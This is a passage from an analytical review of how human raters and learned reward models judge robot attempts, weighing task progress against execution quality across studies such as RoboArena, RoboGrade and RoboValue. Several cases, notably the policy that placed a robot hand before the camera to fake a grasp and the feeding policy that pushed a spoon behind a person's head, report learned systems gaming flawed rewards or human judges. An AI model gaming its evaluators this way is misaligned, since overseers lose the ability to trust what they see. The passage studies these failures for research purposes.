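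The small groups make all the results on training and wording less certain than the p-values imply. The tests treat several hundred judgements as separate observations, but each person made about 50 of them, so one unusual participant could strongly affect a result. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people in the main question experiment for poor understanding or inattention. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

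### Faults that raters miss or cannot see

Raters can penalise a collision only if they notice it. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked twelve people to compare 36 pairs of videos in which a simulated robot arm moved a can from a table to a bin. The participants then watched recordings of their own sessions and explained their choices. All twelve named safety or efficiency as their top priority, yet one had missed a minor collision between the can and the table. Several others said they couldn't judge contact force or power use from the video, and participants said they would consider these factors if they had the information.

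One participant at first thought it essential that the robot not knock the can over, because it probably couldn't pick the can up afterwards. He changed the priority he gave to collisions after seeing a robot push a can down and grab it anyway. This looks like forgiving a fault because the attempt succeeded, but it could equally be a sensible change of belief about what the robot can do, as in the example of the car on the cliff road.

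Lyu and colleagues then built a labelling system to help with these problems. Its buttons jump to each collision and to the moments when the robot picks up and releases the can, with each event filmed from a suitable angle. Charts show where an attempt is unusual for the dataset, for example in the length of its path. The system also chooses the order of the pairs and sends raters messages about their consistency.

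In a test with 42 people, half used this system and half used an ordinary side-by-side video display. Each person compared 105 different pairs and, at regular intervals, judged an earlier pair again, for ten repeats in all. Users of the new system repeated their earlier choice 89% of the time, compared with 79% for users of the ordinary display (p = 0.0046). They took longer, averaging about 31 minutes rather than 23, but did not report a heavier mental load.

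Greater consistency does not show that raters noticed more faults. A rater who always chose the faster robot and ignored every collision would be perfectly consistent. Users of the new system felt better supported in identifying important features, with an average rating of 5.8 out of 7 compared with 4.1. But when asked whether they might have overlooked important details, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 3.9 and 4.0. This question may not be a good measure either, because someone who has missed a collision is unlikely to know it.

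The test changed several things at once, so the improvement could have come from the collision buttons, the charts, the order of the pairs or the encouraging messages. The study supports the idea that raters miss faults, but because every robot in the dataset completed the task, it can't show whether raters forgive faults more readily in an attempt that got further.

The camera can also make an attempt seem more advanced than it is. *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's 2017 announcement of the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes such a case. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but its policy learned to place the hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

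In this case, raters could be attentive and give progress exactly the weight that the task owner intended, but still misjudge the robot because the progress they perceive might be close to 1 when the true value is close to 0. Telling raters to care more about quality would not help much, because a motionless hand that seems to hold an object also seems to hold it carefully. A second camera would reveal the error, and so would asking the robot to lift the object.

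Clip length also limits what raters can judge. A clip of a second or two can show a robot approaching a cup but leave out the spill that follows. Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed some time just to understand the situation in a very short clip, and that longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. In the game Qbert, their policy trained on human comparisons failed to get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

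### Labels as the robot improves

If raters give quality too little weight, the effect should be easiest to see late in training. Early on, one robot may be walking while the other lies on the floor. Later, both may be walking, and they differ mostly in how well they do it. Suppose two attempts have equal progress but differ in quality by 0.3. If raters gave progress and quality the intended weights of 2 and 2, they would choose the better attempt 65% of the time. With weights of 6 and 1, they would choose it 57% of the time, which is not much better than guessing.

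*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) provides some evidence on how labels change during training. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, using comparisons made either by people or by a program that always chose the clip with the higher task reward. Training lasted 500,000 steps, and all the comparisons came in ten rounds during the first 190,000. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority verdict became the label.

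After the first round, when the robot's movements were still mostly random, the human labels produced better policies on all three tasks. Over the first 190,000 steps overall, the two sources of labels produced similar results. After that, the policies trained on human labels fell behind. The table shows their average performance from that point on, with 1 equal to the performance of a policy trained directly on the task's reward.

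| Task | Human labels | Programmed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that labelling becomes harder for people as the robot approaches the target behaviour. They infer this from how the policies performed, but their measure of agreement among raters suggests the opposite. It rose during training from about 0.1 to 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They themselves suggest that choosing had become easier, possibly because more pairs contained one clearly better attempt.

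The gap has at least two other possible explanations. It opened only after the last round of comparisons, when the policies trained for another 310,000 steps with nobody correcting errors in the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues had found that collecting all the comparisons at the start could lead to bizarre behaviour. In the game Pong, for example, their policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which produced endless rallies. The test also favours the program, because success was measured with the same reward that generated its labels. People who valued something else about the robot's movement would score lower even if they made no labelling mistakes.

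The walking task shows how much can depend on the instructions. Metcalf's team borrowed the 2017 rule for Walker, which put movement to the right first and did not require the robot to keep a foot on the ground. In their example of the walking behaviour learned from people, both feet leave the ground, so the robot is running. The raters may not have noticed, but running to the right also satisfies the rule.

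Labels with high agreement can still train worse policies. After the first round, Metcalf's team trained some policies on the 100 pairs with the most agreement and others on 100 random pairs. On the walking task, the high-agreement pairs led to a performance of 0.56, compared with 0.87 for the random pairs. A developer who kept only unanimous labels might keep the pairs where one robot was obviously further along and discard those where raters had to make a closer judgment about quality. The team did not check what distinguished the pairs, so this is only one possible reason.

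### Asking raters for reasons

Requiring raters to give written reasons for their labels takes less effort than adding a new display. *RobotArena ∞* requires written reasons so that raters stay attentive, and found that the reasons also made labels more accurate.

Closer attention should help evaluators catch collisions they would otherwise miss, but it doesn't determine how much a collision should count. The project leaves that judgment to the evaluator by asking which robot performed better overall. RoboArena, a separate project that compares policies on real robots, does the same with an open-ended question.

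Written reasons can still help a researcher tell whether an evaluator missed a fault or saw it and excused it. If an evaluator writes that the robot scratched the table but nearly got the cup onto the shelf, the evaluator saw the scratch and decided that progress mattered more. If the explanation mentions only the cup, the evaluator may have missed the scratch or thought it too trivial to mention, and the researcher would have to ask.

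## Real-robot comparisons in RoboArena and RoboGrade

RoboArena's evaluators choose between two real robots, write a reason for each choice, and score how far each robot got. Researchers can therefore compare a person's preferences with the same person's progress scores. RoboGrade, a later project, adds labels for harm and retries and compares the resulting scores with RoboArena's preferences.

### Three kinds of feedback on one comparison

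*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven policies that can each attempt many different tasks. Evaluators at seven universities ran them on the same type of robot, a single arm with a two-fingered gripper. For each comparison, a central server picked two policies at random and gave the evaluator only their network addresses, so the evaluator didn't know which two they were. The evaluator then arranged a scene, chose a task, ran one policy, returned the objects as closely as possible to their starting positions, and ran the other. Each run lasted until the robot finished or time ran out.

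The evaluator then gave each robot a progress score from 0 to 100, based on the furthest point it had reached. The evaluator also chose which policy they preferred, using any criteria they liked, and explained the choice in writing.

The project collected 612 of these blind comparisons. After each one, the evaluator also ran and scored the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. Atreya and colleagues ranked the seven policies by average progress score across all rollouts, treated this as the true ranking, and tested how well the preferences alone could reproduce it. Rankings based on preferences matched this ranking more closely than a conventional evaluation on 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

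For whole policies, preference and progress largely agree. This could mean that evaluators cared mainly about progress, or that the policies that got further also tended to execute the task better. The test also treats progress as the ground truth, so if evaluators had consistently preferred a careful policy to one that got further, it would have counted their preferences as errors.

In 11% of the individual comparisons, or about 67, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores. The evaluator either gave both robots the same score but preferred one, or preferred the robot with the lower score. The paper prints seven of the evaluators' written explanations, all from pairs with equal scores.

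| What the two robots did | Why the evaluator preferred one |
|---|---|
| Neither put a cloth on a screwdriver | It left the cloth close to a banana, while the other left it near neither object |
| Both finished moving a mouse | It succeeded on the first try, while the other dropped the mouse and picked it up again |
| Both finished the task | It moved quickly after some hesitation, while the other was sluggish |
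| Both picked up a cup instead of pushing it | It then returned to its starting pose, while the other kept grasping the cup |
| Both took an object out of a bowl | It put the object on the table next to the bowl, which seemed more natural |
| Both almost solved the task | It moved decisively, while the other got there by chance after several attempts |
| Both closed a drawer most of the way | It went straight for the drawer, while some plastic food distracted the other |

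Only the evaluator in the cloth example broke the tie by how near the robot came to its target. The other six looked at how the robots worked, so some evaluators notice execution and use it when progress is equal. Atreya and colleagues picked these examples to show that preferences contain information that progress scores miss, so we can't infer from the six-to-one split how common each reason is. The evaluators praised speed, decisiveness and first-try success, and none of the seven explanations mentions a collision, a spill or damage.

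### Why 11% cannot settle the question

The 11% figure combines comparisons in which the evaluator gave both robots equal scores but preferred one, perhaps because it was tidier, with those in which the evaluator preferred the robot with the lower score. Only in the second case did the evaluator accept less progress in return for something else, which is the trade-off that matters for progress bias. The paper doesn't say how many of the 67 or so comparisons belong to each case, so the robot that was further along could have lost in a handful of them or in most.

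The same person also gave both the preference and the progress scores. Someone who has already decided that robot A did better may add a few points to A's progress score, and someone who has just given A the higher score may feel obliged to prefer A. Either tendency would make preferences and progress scores agree more often than if different people had given them.

Even a clean count of the cases where the further-along robot lost wouldn't show how raters weigh progress against quality unless quality was also measured. Suppose that raters compare 100 pairs and prefer the robot with less progress in 11 of them. If the further-along robot executed the task worse in only those 11 pairs, the raters chose quality every time it conflicted with progress. If it executed the task worse in 55 pairs, including those 11, they chose quality in only a fifth of the conflicts. Raters prefer the robot with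 less progress 11% of the time in both cases, but they give progress far more weight in the second.

RoboArena also lacks a reference standard, because evaluators decide for themselves what to base a preference on. An evaluator who always chose the robot that got further would be following the instructions.

### How RoboGrade scores an attempt

RoboGrade, which Navasardyan and colleagues released in November 2026, provides the missing measure of quality. Its 2,301 recorded episodes come from 23 earlier collections and show 15 types of robot. About 58% of the attempts succeeded. A harmful event occurs in 33.2% of the episodes and a retry in 31.9%.

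OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol produced the first set of labels. For each group of similar recordings, it wrote a checklist of milestones based on the instruction and the opening frames, then marked which milestones each robot achieved. In a separate pass, it judged whether the robot had finished the task and noted when each harmful event and retry began. It could request close-ups or extra frames when the evidence was unclear.

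People then reviewed 756 recordings flagged with a warning because the model's labels were uncertain, differed from those in the original collection, or conflicted between the two passes. The final label matched the model's in 73% of these recordings for completion, 82% for severity of harm and 89% for retries. Reviewers also checked 400 recordings without a warning and left the labels unchanged in 90% of them.

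The reviewers could see the model's labels, which may have made them more likely to agree, and they could also have missed short events that the model missed. Even so, the procedure checks for each fault separately, while a rater comparing two videos has to notice everything at once.

The labels feed into a formula for execution quality:

score = B − H − R − u

B is the base for completion or progress, H and R are the penalties for harm and retries, and u is the point lost for an unrecoverable ending. The score can't go below 0 or above 5, and a robot that achieves any milestone gets at least 1.

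In one worked example, a robot has to place three rings, with separate milestones for picking up and placing each one. The robot picks up all three and places two, but the third falls off the table and out of reach. It has achieved five of six milestones, so its base score is 4 × 5/6 = 3.33. Losing the ring counts as severe harm, which subtracts 2 points, and makes the task unrecoverable, which subtracts another. That leaves 0.33, so the robot receives the minimum score of 1. In another recording, a robot makes the same progress but its ring lands within reach. This counts as minor harm, so the score is 3.33 − 0.5 = 2.83.

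These two attempts would rate equally on progress alone. Their scores differ by almost two points, although the minimum keeps the first robot from losing all its credit for progress.

### Agreement with people who watched the videos

Two reviewers who had not helped set the penalties compared 200 pairs of recordings. Both robots in a pair attempted the same task in the same setup, and the reviewers saw only the instruction and the videos. The score matched their choices 80% of the time on average, while the reviewers agreed with each other 88% of the time.

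The eight-point difference makes a large disagreement about values unlikely across the whole set, but there could still be one in the few pairs where progress and quality conflict. Navasardyan and colleagues attribute some of the mismatches to brief retries and harmful events that reviewers overlooked. Reviewers also mentioned speed, which the formula includes only through retries.

Overlooked faults can look exactly like a bias towards progress. In the earlier example of the two-weight model, attempt A made more progress, attempt B had much better quality, and the task owner gave progress and quality a weight of 2 each. Suppose every rater shares those weights, but half of them miss what A broke and think the two attempts were equally well done. Raters who notice the damage choose A 27% of the time, and those who miss it choose A 60% of the time, so A gets about 43% of the votes. An analyst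 who knew the true difference in quality and kept the progress weight at 2 would estimate a quality weight of about 1. The raters would seem to care about half as much about quality as the owner does, even though they care equally and half of them just missed the damage.

Agreement between reviewers can't rule this out. Two reviewers who both miss a collision will agree, and the score will then seem wrong.

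### RoboArena's preferences by outcome

Navasardyan and colleagues also compared their score with RoboArena evaluators' choices, grouping the pairs by outcome. For pairs where both robots succeeded, they added a baseline that used only progress, without the penalties.

| Outcome of the pair | Evaluator's verdict | Matched by quality score | Matched by progress alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success, one failure | All verdicts | 91% | Not reported |
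| Two failures | Tie | 85% | Not reported |
| Two failures | Preference | 45% | Not reported |
| Two successes | Tie | 35% | 83% |
| Two successes with equal progress scores from the evaluator | Preference | 70% | 20% |

When only one robot succeeded, the evaluators' judgments nearly always matched the score. The exceptions came from different definitions of success. An evaluator might count lifting an object as success even if the robot later dropped it, while RoboGrade checks whether the goal still holds at the end. The evaluators may have carried over their definition from RoboArena's progress score, which measures the furthest point reached, rather than given too much credit for progress.

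The 91% figure also can't show whether the evaluators and the formula share a preference for completion. Under the formula, severe harm is the main reason a finished attempt can score below an unfinished one. Only 132 of RoboGrade's 2,301 recordings contain severe harm. If it is just as rare among the RoboArena pairs, evaluators could ignore it completely and still agree with the score most of the time.

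When both robots failed, the score reproduced most ties but fewer than half of the preferences. Evaluators sometimes gave credit for early actions, such as reaching for the correct object, before either robot had achieved a milestone, when RoboGrade's checklist gives both zero progress. They were responding to differences in progress too small for the score to measure, like the evaluator who favoured the cloth left near the banana. Preferring the robot that got slightly further is reasonable if neither did any harm, because there is little else to compare.

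Pairs in which both attempts succeeded give the most direct evidence about minor faults. When evaluators called such a pair a tie, the quality score matched their verdict only 35% of the time, compared with 83% for progress alone. Most of the quality score's mismatches involved retries and minor harm. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that evaluators often gave these events little weight when they judged two successful attempts equivalent.

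But a score with half-point penalties will produce fewer ties than a measure that gives most successful attempts the same value. Suppose an evaluator sees a robot bump a box and minds it slightly, but records a tie because the difference seems too small to matter. This counts as a disagreement with the score, even though the evaluator may have penalized the bump by the same half point and only wanted a larger difference before choosing a winner.

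In some pairs, the evaluator gave both successful robots the same progress score but still preferred one, usually the one with fewer or milder faults. Progress alone matched 20% of these preferences, probably only because RoboGrade's labels sometimes differed from the evaluator's own scores. Adding the penalties for harm and retries raised agreement to 70%.

How often the evaluators called ties determines which description fits them better. If the percentages in the last two rows of the table applied to all pairs of successes, the quality score would match more verdicts than progress alone only when fewer than about half of the verdicts were ties. The paper doesn't report the number of pairs behind any of the percentages, so it's unclear which description fits better.

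These results suggest that many evaluators overlook or excuse small faults once the task is done. They don't show evaluators choosing progress over quality, because two robots that both finished made the same progress. Testing that directly would require pairs where the robot that got further also did more damage.

### What one reviewer ranked highest

In a smaller test, a human reviewer ranked 10 to 15 recordings for each of three tasks, always placing successful attempts above failed ones. Navasardyan and colleagues then compared this ranking with the rankings given by the score and by its parts, and the table shows the average rank correlations. They also tested two reward models, which are discussed with the models trained to predict progress.

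| Ranking by | All attempts | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full quality score | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| More progress | Not reported | Not applicable | 0.45 |
| Fewer retries | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Less severe harm | 0.16 | 0.27 | −0.17 |

The reviewer seems to have ranked attempts first by whether the robot finished, then mainly by retries among the successes and by progress among the failures. In both groups, a single part of the score matched the reviewer's order better than the whole score did. Harm was only weakly related to the reviewer's order, and among the failures the reviewer ranked the more harmful attempts slightly higher, possibly because a robot that gets further before failing has more opportunities to knock something over.

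These results all come from one person and very few recordings. If half the attempts at a task succeeded, each correlation within an outcome would compare only five to eight attempts. With so few attempts, unrelated rankings typically give correlations of 0.4 or 0.5, positive or negative. Averaging over three tasks reduces this noise to about 0.25, which is still larger than the difference between the correlations for progress and retries among the failures. The correlation of 0.78 for retries among the successes is harder to dismiss as chance.

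A dislike of retries doesn't necessarily show concern for careful work, either. A robot that needs a second attempt is behind its rival for much of the video and usually finishes later, so someone who only wanted the task done sooner would also rank it lower. A researcher could separate these motives by comparing a robot that retries quickly with one that works slowly but gets it right the first time, so that both finish at the same time.

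### Expert grades and forced choices

Experts who grade against a list of criteria seem less likely to judge by completion alone. In *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), ten experts graded each robot recording from 1 to 10 for completion, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency. They knew whether the robot had succeeded. In ambiguous cases, they were instructed to consider completion first and then adjust the grade for the other criteria, so some of the priority for completion came from the instructions.

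Each expert's grades correlated at about 0.91 with those of the rest of the panel, while a label of success or failure correlated at only 0.53 with the panel's average grade. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a label with two values can't reproduce a finely graded order. The highest correlation the label could reach is about 0.84, because 37.4% of the attempts in the graded collection failed. Reaching it would require every success to have a better grade than every failure.

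A correlation of 0.53 is well below that limit. If the test recordings contain the same share of failures, it implies that a randomly chosen success has a better grade than a randomly chosen failure about 82% of the time. The recordings cover more than 50 tasks, so many of the pairs in which the failure has the better grade would compare a graceful failure at one task with a clumsy success at another. Such pairs don't show what the experts would have chosen between two attempts at the same task.

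Liu and colleagues also combined physical measurements, such as smoothness and completion time, into a single score. Its correlation with the expert grades was 0.78 with hand-picked weights and rose to 0.90 after a program tuned the weights to match the experts' rankings, almost the same as the correlation between experts. The measurements evidently captured most of what the experts cared about, but the hand-picked weights did not reflect how the experts weighed one quality against another.

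These trade-offs can change which policy looks best. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the expert grades and used it, instead of people, to grade new attempts by several policies. One policy succeeded in 56% of its attempts and received an average grade of 2.43, while another succeeded in 40% and received 3.70. A developer would choose the first policy based on success rate but the second based on the grades.

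Forced choices offer another check, because people can't call two successes equal. In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had three people compare simulated robots in two settings. In each setting, the three judged 200 pairs, split almost evenly among pairs with two successes, two failures, and one of each. The instructions required a choice and listed smoothness, continuity, task completion and control of force as criteria, without weighting them.

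All three people chose the same video in 78.5% of pairs in one setting and 80% in the other, which implies that any two of them agreed about 86% of the time. That is close to the 88% for RoboGrade's reviewers. People can therefore often agree even when choosing between two successes. However, Wang and colleagues don't report agreement separately for each combination of outcomes, so the result doesn't show whether completion overrode the other criteria.

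The paper describes two pairs of attempts in which both succeeded or both failed. An AI judge preferred a smooth success on the first try to a success after a failed grasp. It also preferred a failed attempt that reached into a box for a block to one that made only small oscillating movements. RoboGrade's ranking test follows the same pattern, ranking successes by retries and failures by progress. But these two pairs were chosen as illustrations for the paper, and the preferences came from an AI model rather than people.

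Larger panels show that people can judge fine differences between successful attempts. In *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), 15 people graded 105 simulated rollouts from 1 (failure) to 5 (perfect). The reliability of one person's grades, by a standard measure, was 0.82 for all the rollouts but only 0.58 for the 81 successes.

The value would fall even if people graded every rollout equally carefully, because the measure compares the differences between rollouts with the disagreement among raters, and removing the failures removes the largest differences. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people judge less carefully once they know the robot finished. The average of all 15 grades was still very reliable among the successes, at 0.95.

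Genua and colleagues then tested which automatic measures predicted these averages. A judge based on estimated progress correlated with them at 0.50 over all rollouts but only 0.25 among successes. Their own method, SPECTRA, which measures how far objects stray from the positions and alignments seen in good demonstrations, reached 0.81 over all rollouts and 0.61 among successes. In a peg-insertion task, people gave the highest grades to the attempts that aligned the peg most precisely, rather than to the shortest or smoothest ones.

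So people do respond to fine details of execution when asked about them. However, the grading scale reserved its lowest grade for failure, so raters could not express a preference for a careful unfinished attempt over a reckless finished one.

### Asking for progress and quality separately

RoboArena's evaluators gave both a progress score and a preference, so each answer could have influenced the other. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment that avoided this by asking different people about progress and performance. Two groups of 18 watched the same five recordings of a robot making tea. At regular points, one group estimated the robot's progress from 0 to 100, and the other rated its performance on the same scale. The table shows each group's average answer at the end of each recording.

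| What happened | Progress | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The robot did everything correctly | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| It dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| It missed the stirrer and stirred without it | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| It missed the stirrer but went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| It dropped the cup at the start and failed the task | 23.4 | 91.0 |

Dropping the cup onto the table barely changed the estimates of progress (the difference from the flawless recording was not significant), but it lowered the ratings by about 32 points (p < 0.01). People therefore treated the same fault as trivial or serious depending on what they had to judge. A dropped cup should not affect a progress score, but a developer who used that score as the robot's whole reward would give careless handling almost the full reward.

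The last recording shows the opposite problem. The robot lost the cup at the start and completed only one of six subtasks, yet people rated it 91.0 because its most recent movements looked fine. Yu and colleagues explain that these ratings reflect the quality of the movements rather than how much of the task is complete. Training a robot on such ratings could reward it for moving well during a task it had already failed.

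People also agreed more closely about progress. For the recording where the robot dropped the cup onto the table, the standard deviation between people averaged 16.1 points for progress and 22.5 for the ratings. For the failed recording, the averages were 15.6 and 28.3. If the same holds when people compare two attempts, pooling their choices could favour progress even if no individual does, because disagreements about which robot worked better would partly cancel out, leaving the agreement about which got further. Some of the spread may only reflect how generous people are with points, though, which would matter less in a comparison.

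In a further experiment in the lobby of a university building, 40 passers-by steered a robot arm to pour a topping onto ice cream, and 34 succeeded. Each person then watched a replay that paused ten times, and gave a progress estimate and a rating at each pause. Progress estimates again varied less between people than ratings did, with an average standard deviation of 11.6 compared with 25.5. Every failed demonstration ended with a progress estimate below 90, while the successful ones averaged 98.8.

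These people were judging their own work, and each gave both answers, as in RoboArena. But before each pair of questions, the experimenter explained the difference between the two, then asked them in random order. RoboArena never asked for a separate rating of execution, so when an evaluator preferred the robot that got further, the numbers don't show whether the evaluator also thought that robot had done the job worse.

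## Robot reward models trained to predict progress

A reward model can favour progress even if nobody has compared two robots. Many developers train these models on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot completing a task, usually with a person controlling it. The labels are based on elapsed time in the recording.

### Elapsed time as a label

In a demonstration with T frames, the training program labels frame t with t/T. If a robot takes 100 frames to put a cup on a shelf, frame 25 gets a label of 0.25 and the last frame gets 1. The network learns to predict these numbers from the video and the instruction, and its predictions serve as rewards throughout each new attempt. The labels take almost no work to produce, and frequent feedback can help a robot learn faster than a single reward at the end.

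The method assumes that the robot advances steadily. If the cup slips onto the table at frame 40 and the robot picks it up again at frame 60, the labels rise from 0.40 to 0.60, although the robot has only regained the progress it lost. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained on time labels may reward actions that lose progress.

Execution quality doesn't affect the labels. Each video's labels run from 0 to 1 whether or not the robot scrapes the shelf, and whether it is fast or slow. In the model with two weights, this amounts to a positive weight on progress and a weight of zero on quality.

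ReWiND, a reward model from 2025, adds artificial failures to its training data by playing part of a demonstration backwards. This teaches the model to lower its score when a robot undoes its progress, such as by taking a cup back off the shelf where it had just put it. But a reversed video contains only scenes from a successful attempt, so it can't teach the model what a broken cup looks like.

### A metric that a clock can pass

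Developers commonly test these models with value-order correlation. They run the model on videos of successful attempts and calculate the correlation between its scores and the order of the frames. A result of 1 means that the scores rise from each frame to the next. Both the test and the training labels are based on the assumption that later frames show more progress, so a program that only counted frames would get a perfect result.

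Suppose a robot moves a lid to a table and hits a bowl in the fourth of five frames. One model gives the frames scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which have a rank correlation of 1 with the frame order. Another gives scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, which drop at the collision and have a rank correlation of 0.5. A careful owner would prefer the second model, even though it does worse on rank correlation.

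*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for models that only track time. Videos of successful attempts are played forwards and then backwards, so a good model's scores should rise and then fall. The test result is the correlation between the model's scores and the correct order, averaged over the two halves.

| Model | Forwards only | Forwards, then backwards |
|---|---|---|
| A frame counter (calculated) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
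| TOPReward-32B | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Robometer | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 |

TOPReward uses the probability that a general vision-language model outputs "true" when asked whether the robot has completed the task. Its average of 0.25 implies a correlation of about −0.4 in the backwards half, so its scores tended to rise while the robot appeared to undo its work. Robometer, whose training includes reversed videos, did much better.

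Passing this test shows only that a model's score falls when work is undone. Some mistakes don't undo any work, such as hitting a bowl with a lid while moving the lid to the table. Liu and colleagues therefore also filmed robots that made a mistake and then carried on, corrected it, or tried and failed to correct it. A model passed a video only if its score moved in the right direction at every stage.

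Choosing directions at random would pass about 17% of these videos. Robometer passed 25% and GPT-6.1 Sol 33%. The best model, a later version of Robo-Dopamine, passed 39%, but it also had one demonstration of each task. RoboReward passed about 3%, probably because its score has just five levels and often doesn't change when a mistake occurs.

### Three reward models on RoboArena's recordings

Tian and colleagues tested three models on recordings from RoboArena. They trained ReWiND on a large collection of demonstrations. For GVL, which needs no training, they showed GPT-5 the frames of each video in random order and had it score each one. The third, Dopamine (also called Robo-Dopamine), is a vision-language model that its developers trained to predict progress. It also uses a picture of the finished task.

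The test covered 723 tasks, with two to six attempts at each. Whenever the evaluator gave two attempts different progress scores, the researchers checked whether the model also ranked the higher-scoring attempt above the other. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 427 | 0.72–0.77 |
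| Turning objects to a new position, or pouring | 98 | Low to mid 0.6s |
| Using tools, such as a whiteboard eraser | 47 | 0.52–0.62 |

The other types were pushing or pulling, opening or closing, and stacking. Accuracy generally fell as tasks required finer control.

The researchers also plotted the predicted rewards during two failures. In one, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting the bowl, and all three models' rewards kept rising while the lid struck the bowl. In the other, a robot poured nuts from a cup, and the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising as some of the nuts landed outside the plate.

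### What the human scores measured

Tian and colleagues conclude that the models reward behaviour that people would penalise. The two videos fit this conclusion, but the accuracy figures support it less than they seem to. The researchers describe human comparisons as their ground truth, yet they ranked the attempts by RoboArena's 0–100 scores, which record the furthest point each robot reached.

A model that measured this point perfectly but ignored all damage would therefore get every pair right, so the low accuracy on tool use mainly shows that the models misjudged progress. The researchers also left out pairs with equal scores, where evaluators' written reasons were most clearly about how the robots worked.

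Some evaluators may have lowered a progress score because of a spill, in which case the reference would partly reflect execution quality. But in the tea-making experiment described earlier, dropping a cup barely changed people's estimates of progress. If RoboArena's evaluators behaved similarly, the reference understates how much people care about quality, and the models might disagree more with a better reference.

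The researchers scored each attempt by adding up a model's rewards over all the frames, which could have the opposite effect. This method has the same flaw as rewarding closeness at every step in the hovering example. Suppose robot A's score rises steadily to 1 over 100 frames and the attempt ends. Robot B reaches 0.8 at frame 80 and stays there until time runs out at frame 300. Robot A's total is about 50, while robot B's is about 208. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because A's average is 0.5 and B's is 0.69. Even a perfect progress model would put B first, so some of the errors may come from adding up the rewards.

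The two videos are more direct evidence, although the researchers chose them as illustrations. GVL's prompt mentioned unsafe behaviour and allowed a reward of 0 for a clear safety violation, so its failure can't be blamed on an instruction to judge only progress. It could still be a failure of perception. The prompt required GPT-5 to evaluate each frame independently, and a collision is easier to recognise from the movement between frames, though spilled nuts remain visible afterwards.

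### Prompting with examples of failure

Tian and colleagues then tried to improve GVL by adding examples of bad behaviour to its prompt. First they used a language model to summarise evaluators' comments on each task into short descriptions of typical failures, such as a robot grasping the right object but not releasing it. These descriptions made little or no difference.

Adding frames from videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and placing, but it was not enough for tool use. Failures on the simple tasks are often obvious, as when a robot takes the wrong object.

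The third version also included a reward for each frame of a failed attempt. No person had supplied these rewards, so the researchers had GVL score a pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the evaluator's preference. They used the scores for the less-preferred robot as the example. This improved accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. In one video, a robot dropped a whiteboard wiper, and GVL's reward fell sharply at the drop only when the prompt included an example with frame-by-frame rewards.

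The results suggest that a general description of bad behaviour isn't enough for these models to recognise it in a video. But the experiment compared different kinds of failure example with one another and with no examples, so it doesn't show whether videos of good attempts would have helped as much. The comments also came from people who had evaluated the same tasks, and a developer with a new task wouldn't have such comments.

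The models might instead make these errors because cameras don't record force, touch or sound. Tian and colleagues reply that people judge these behaviours accurately without such information. This reply is weaker for RoboArena than it would be for an online study, because RoboArena's evaluators ran the robots themselves and could hear a collision or look at the scene from another angle.

### When progress and quality rise together

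Human raters can prefer the careful robot, but a reward model trained on their comparisons can still reward only progress, even if the raters are unbiased. This can happen through causal confusion, in which a model predicts preferences from a feature that only correlates with what the raters care about.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed the general problem in simulation. A computer labeled the better of two robot attempts using each task's true reward, so the labels contained no human bias. The researchers trained reward models on more than 50,000 pairs, tested them on new pairs, and used them to train policies.

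| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Policy's success with the learned reward | Policy's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the attempts approached the person's mouth from the front. The further forward the spoon was, the closer it usually was to the mouth, so the reward model learned to favour moving forward. The policy trained on this reward moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. This policy scored higher on the learned reward than a policy trained on the true reward did, so poor optimisation did not cause the failure.

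Tien and colleagues did not test progress against execution quality, but the two-weight model shows how the same confusion could arise. Suppose raters give progress and quality a weight of 2 each, and the two are equal in every training video. An attempt with progress and quality of 0.5 has a score of 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. A reward model with a weight of 4 on progress and 0 on quality produces the same score, and it predicts every choice in the data just as well.

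The difference appears only when progress and quality diverge. In the earlier pair, attempt A leads by 0.2 in progress but trails by 0.7 in quality. The raters would choose A 27% of the time, but the reward model with weights of 4 and 0 predicts 69%. Neither more comparisons of the original kind nor a test on new pairs from the same source would correct this error.

In real recordings, progress and quality don't always rise together. More than a third of the successful attempts in RoboGrade involved harm or a retry. A network could still rely mainly on progress if faults are rare in its training pairs or hard to see. Reinforcement learning would then make the problem worse by moving the policy towards attempts that score well, including careless ones unlike anything in the training data.

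### Scoring the final state

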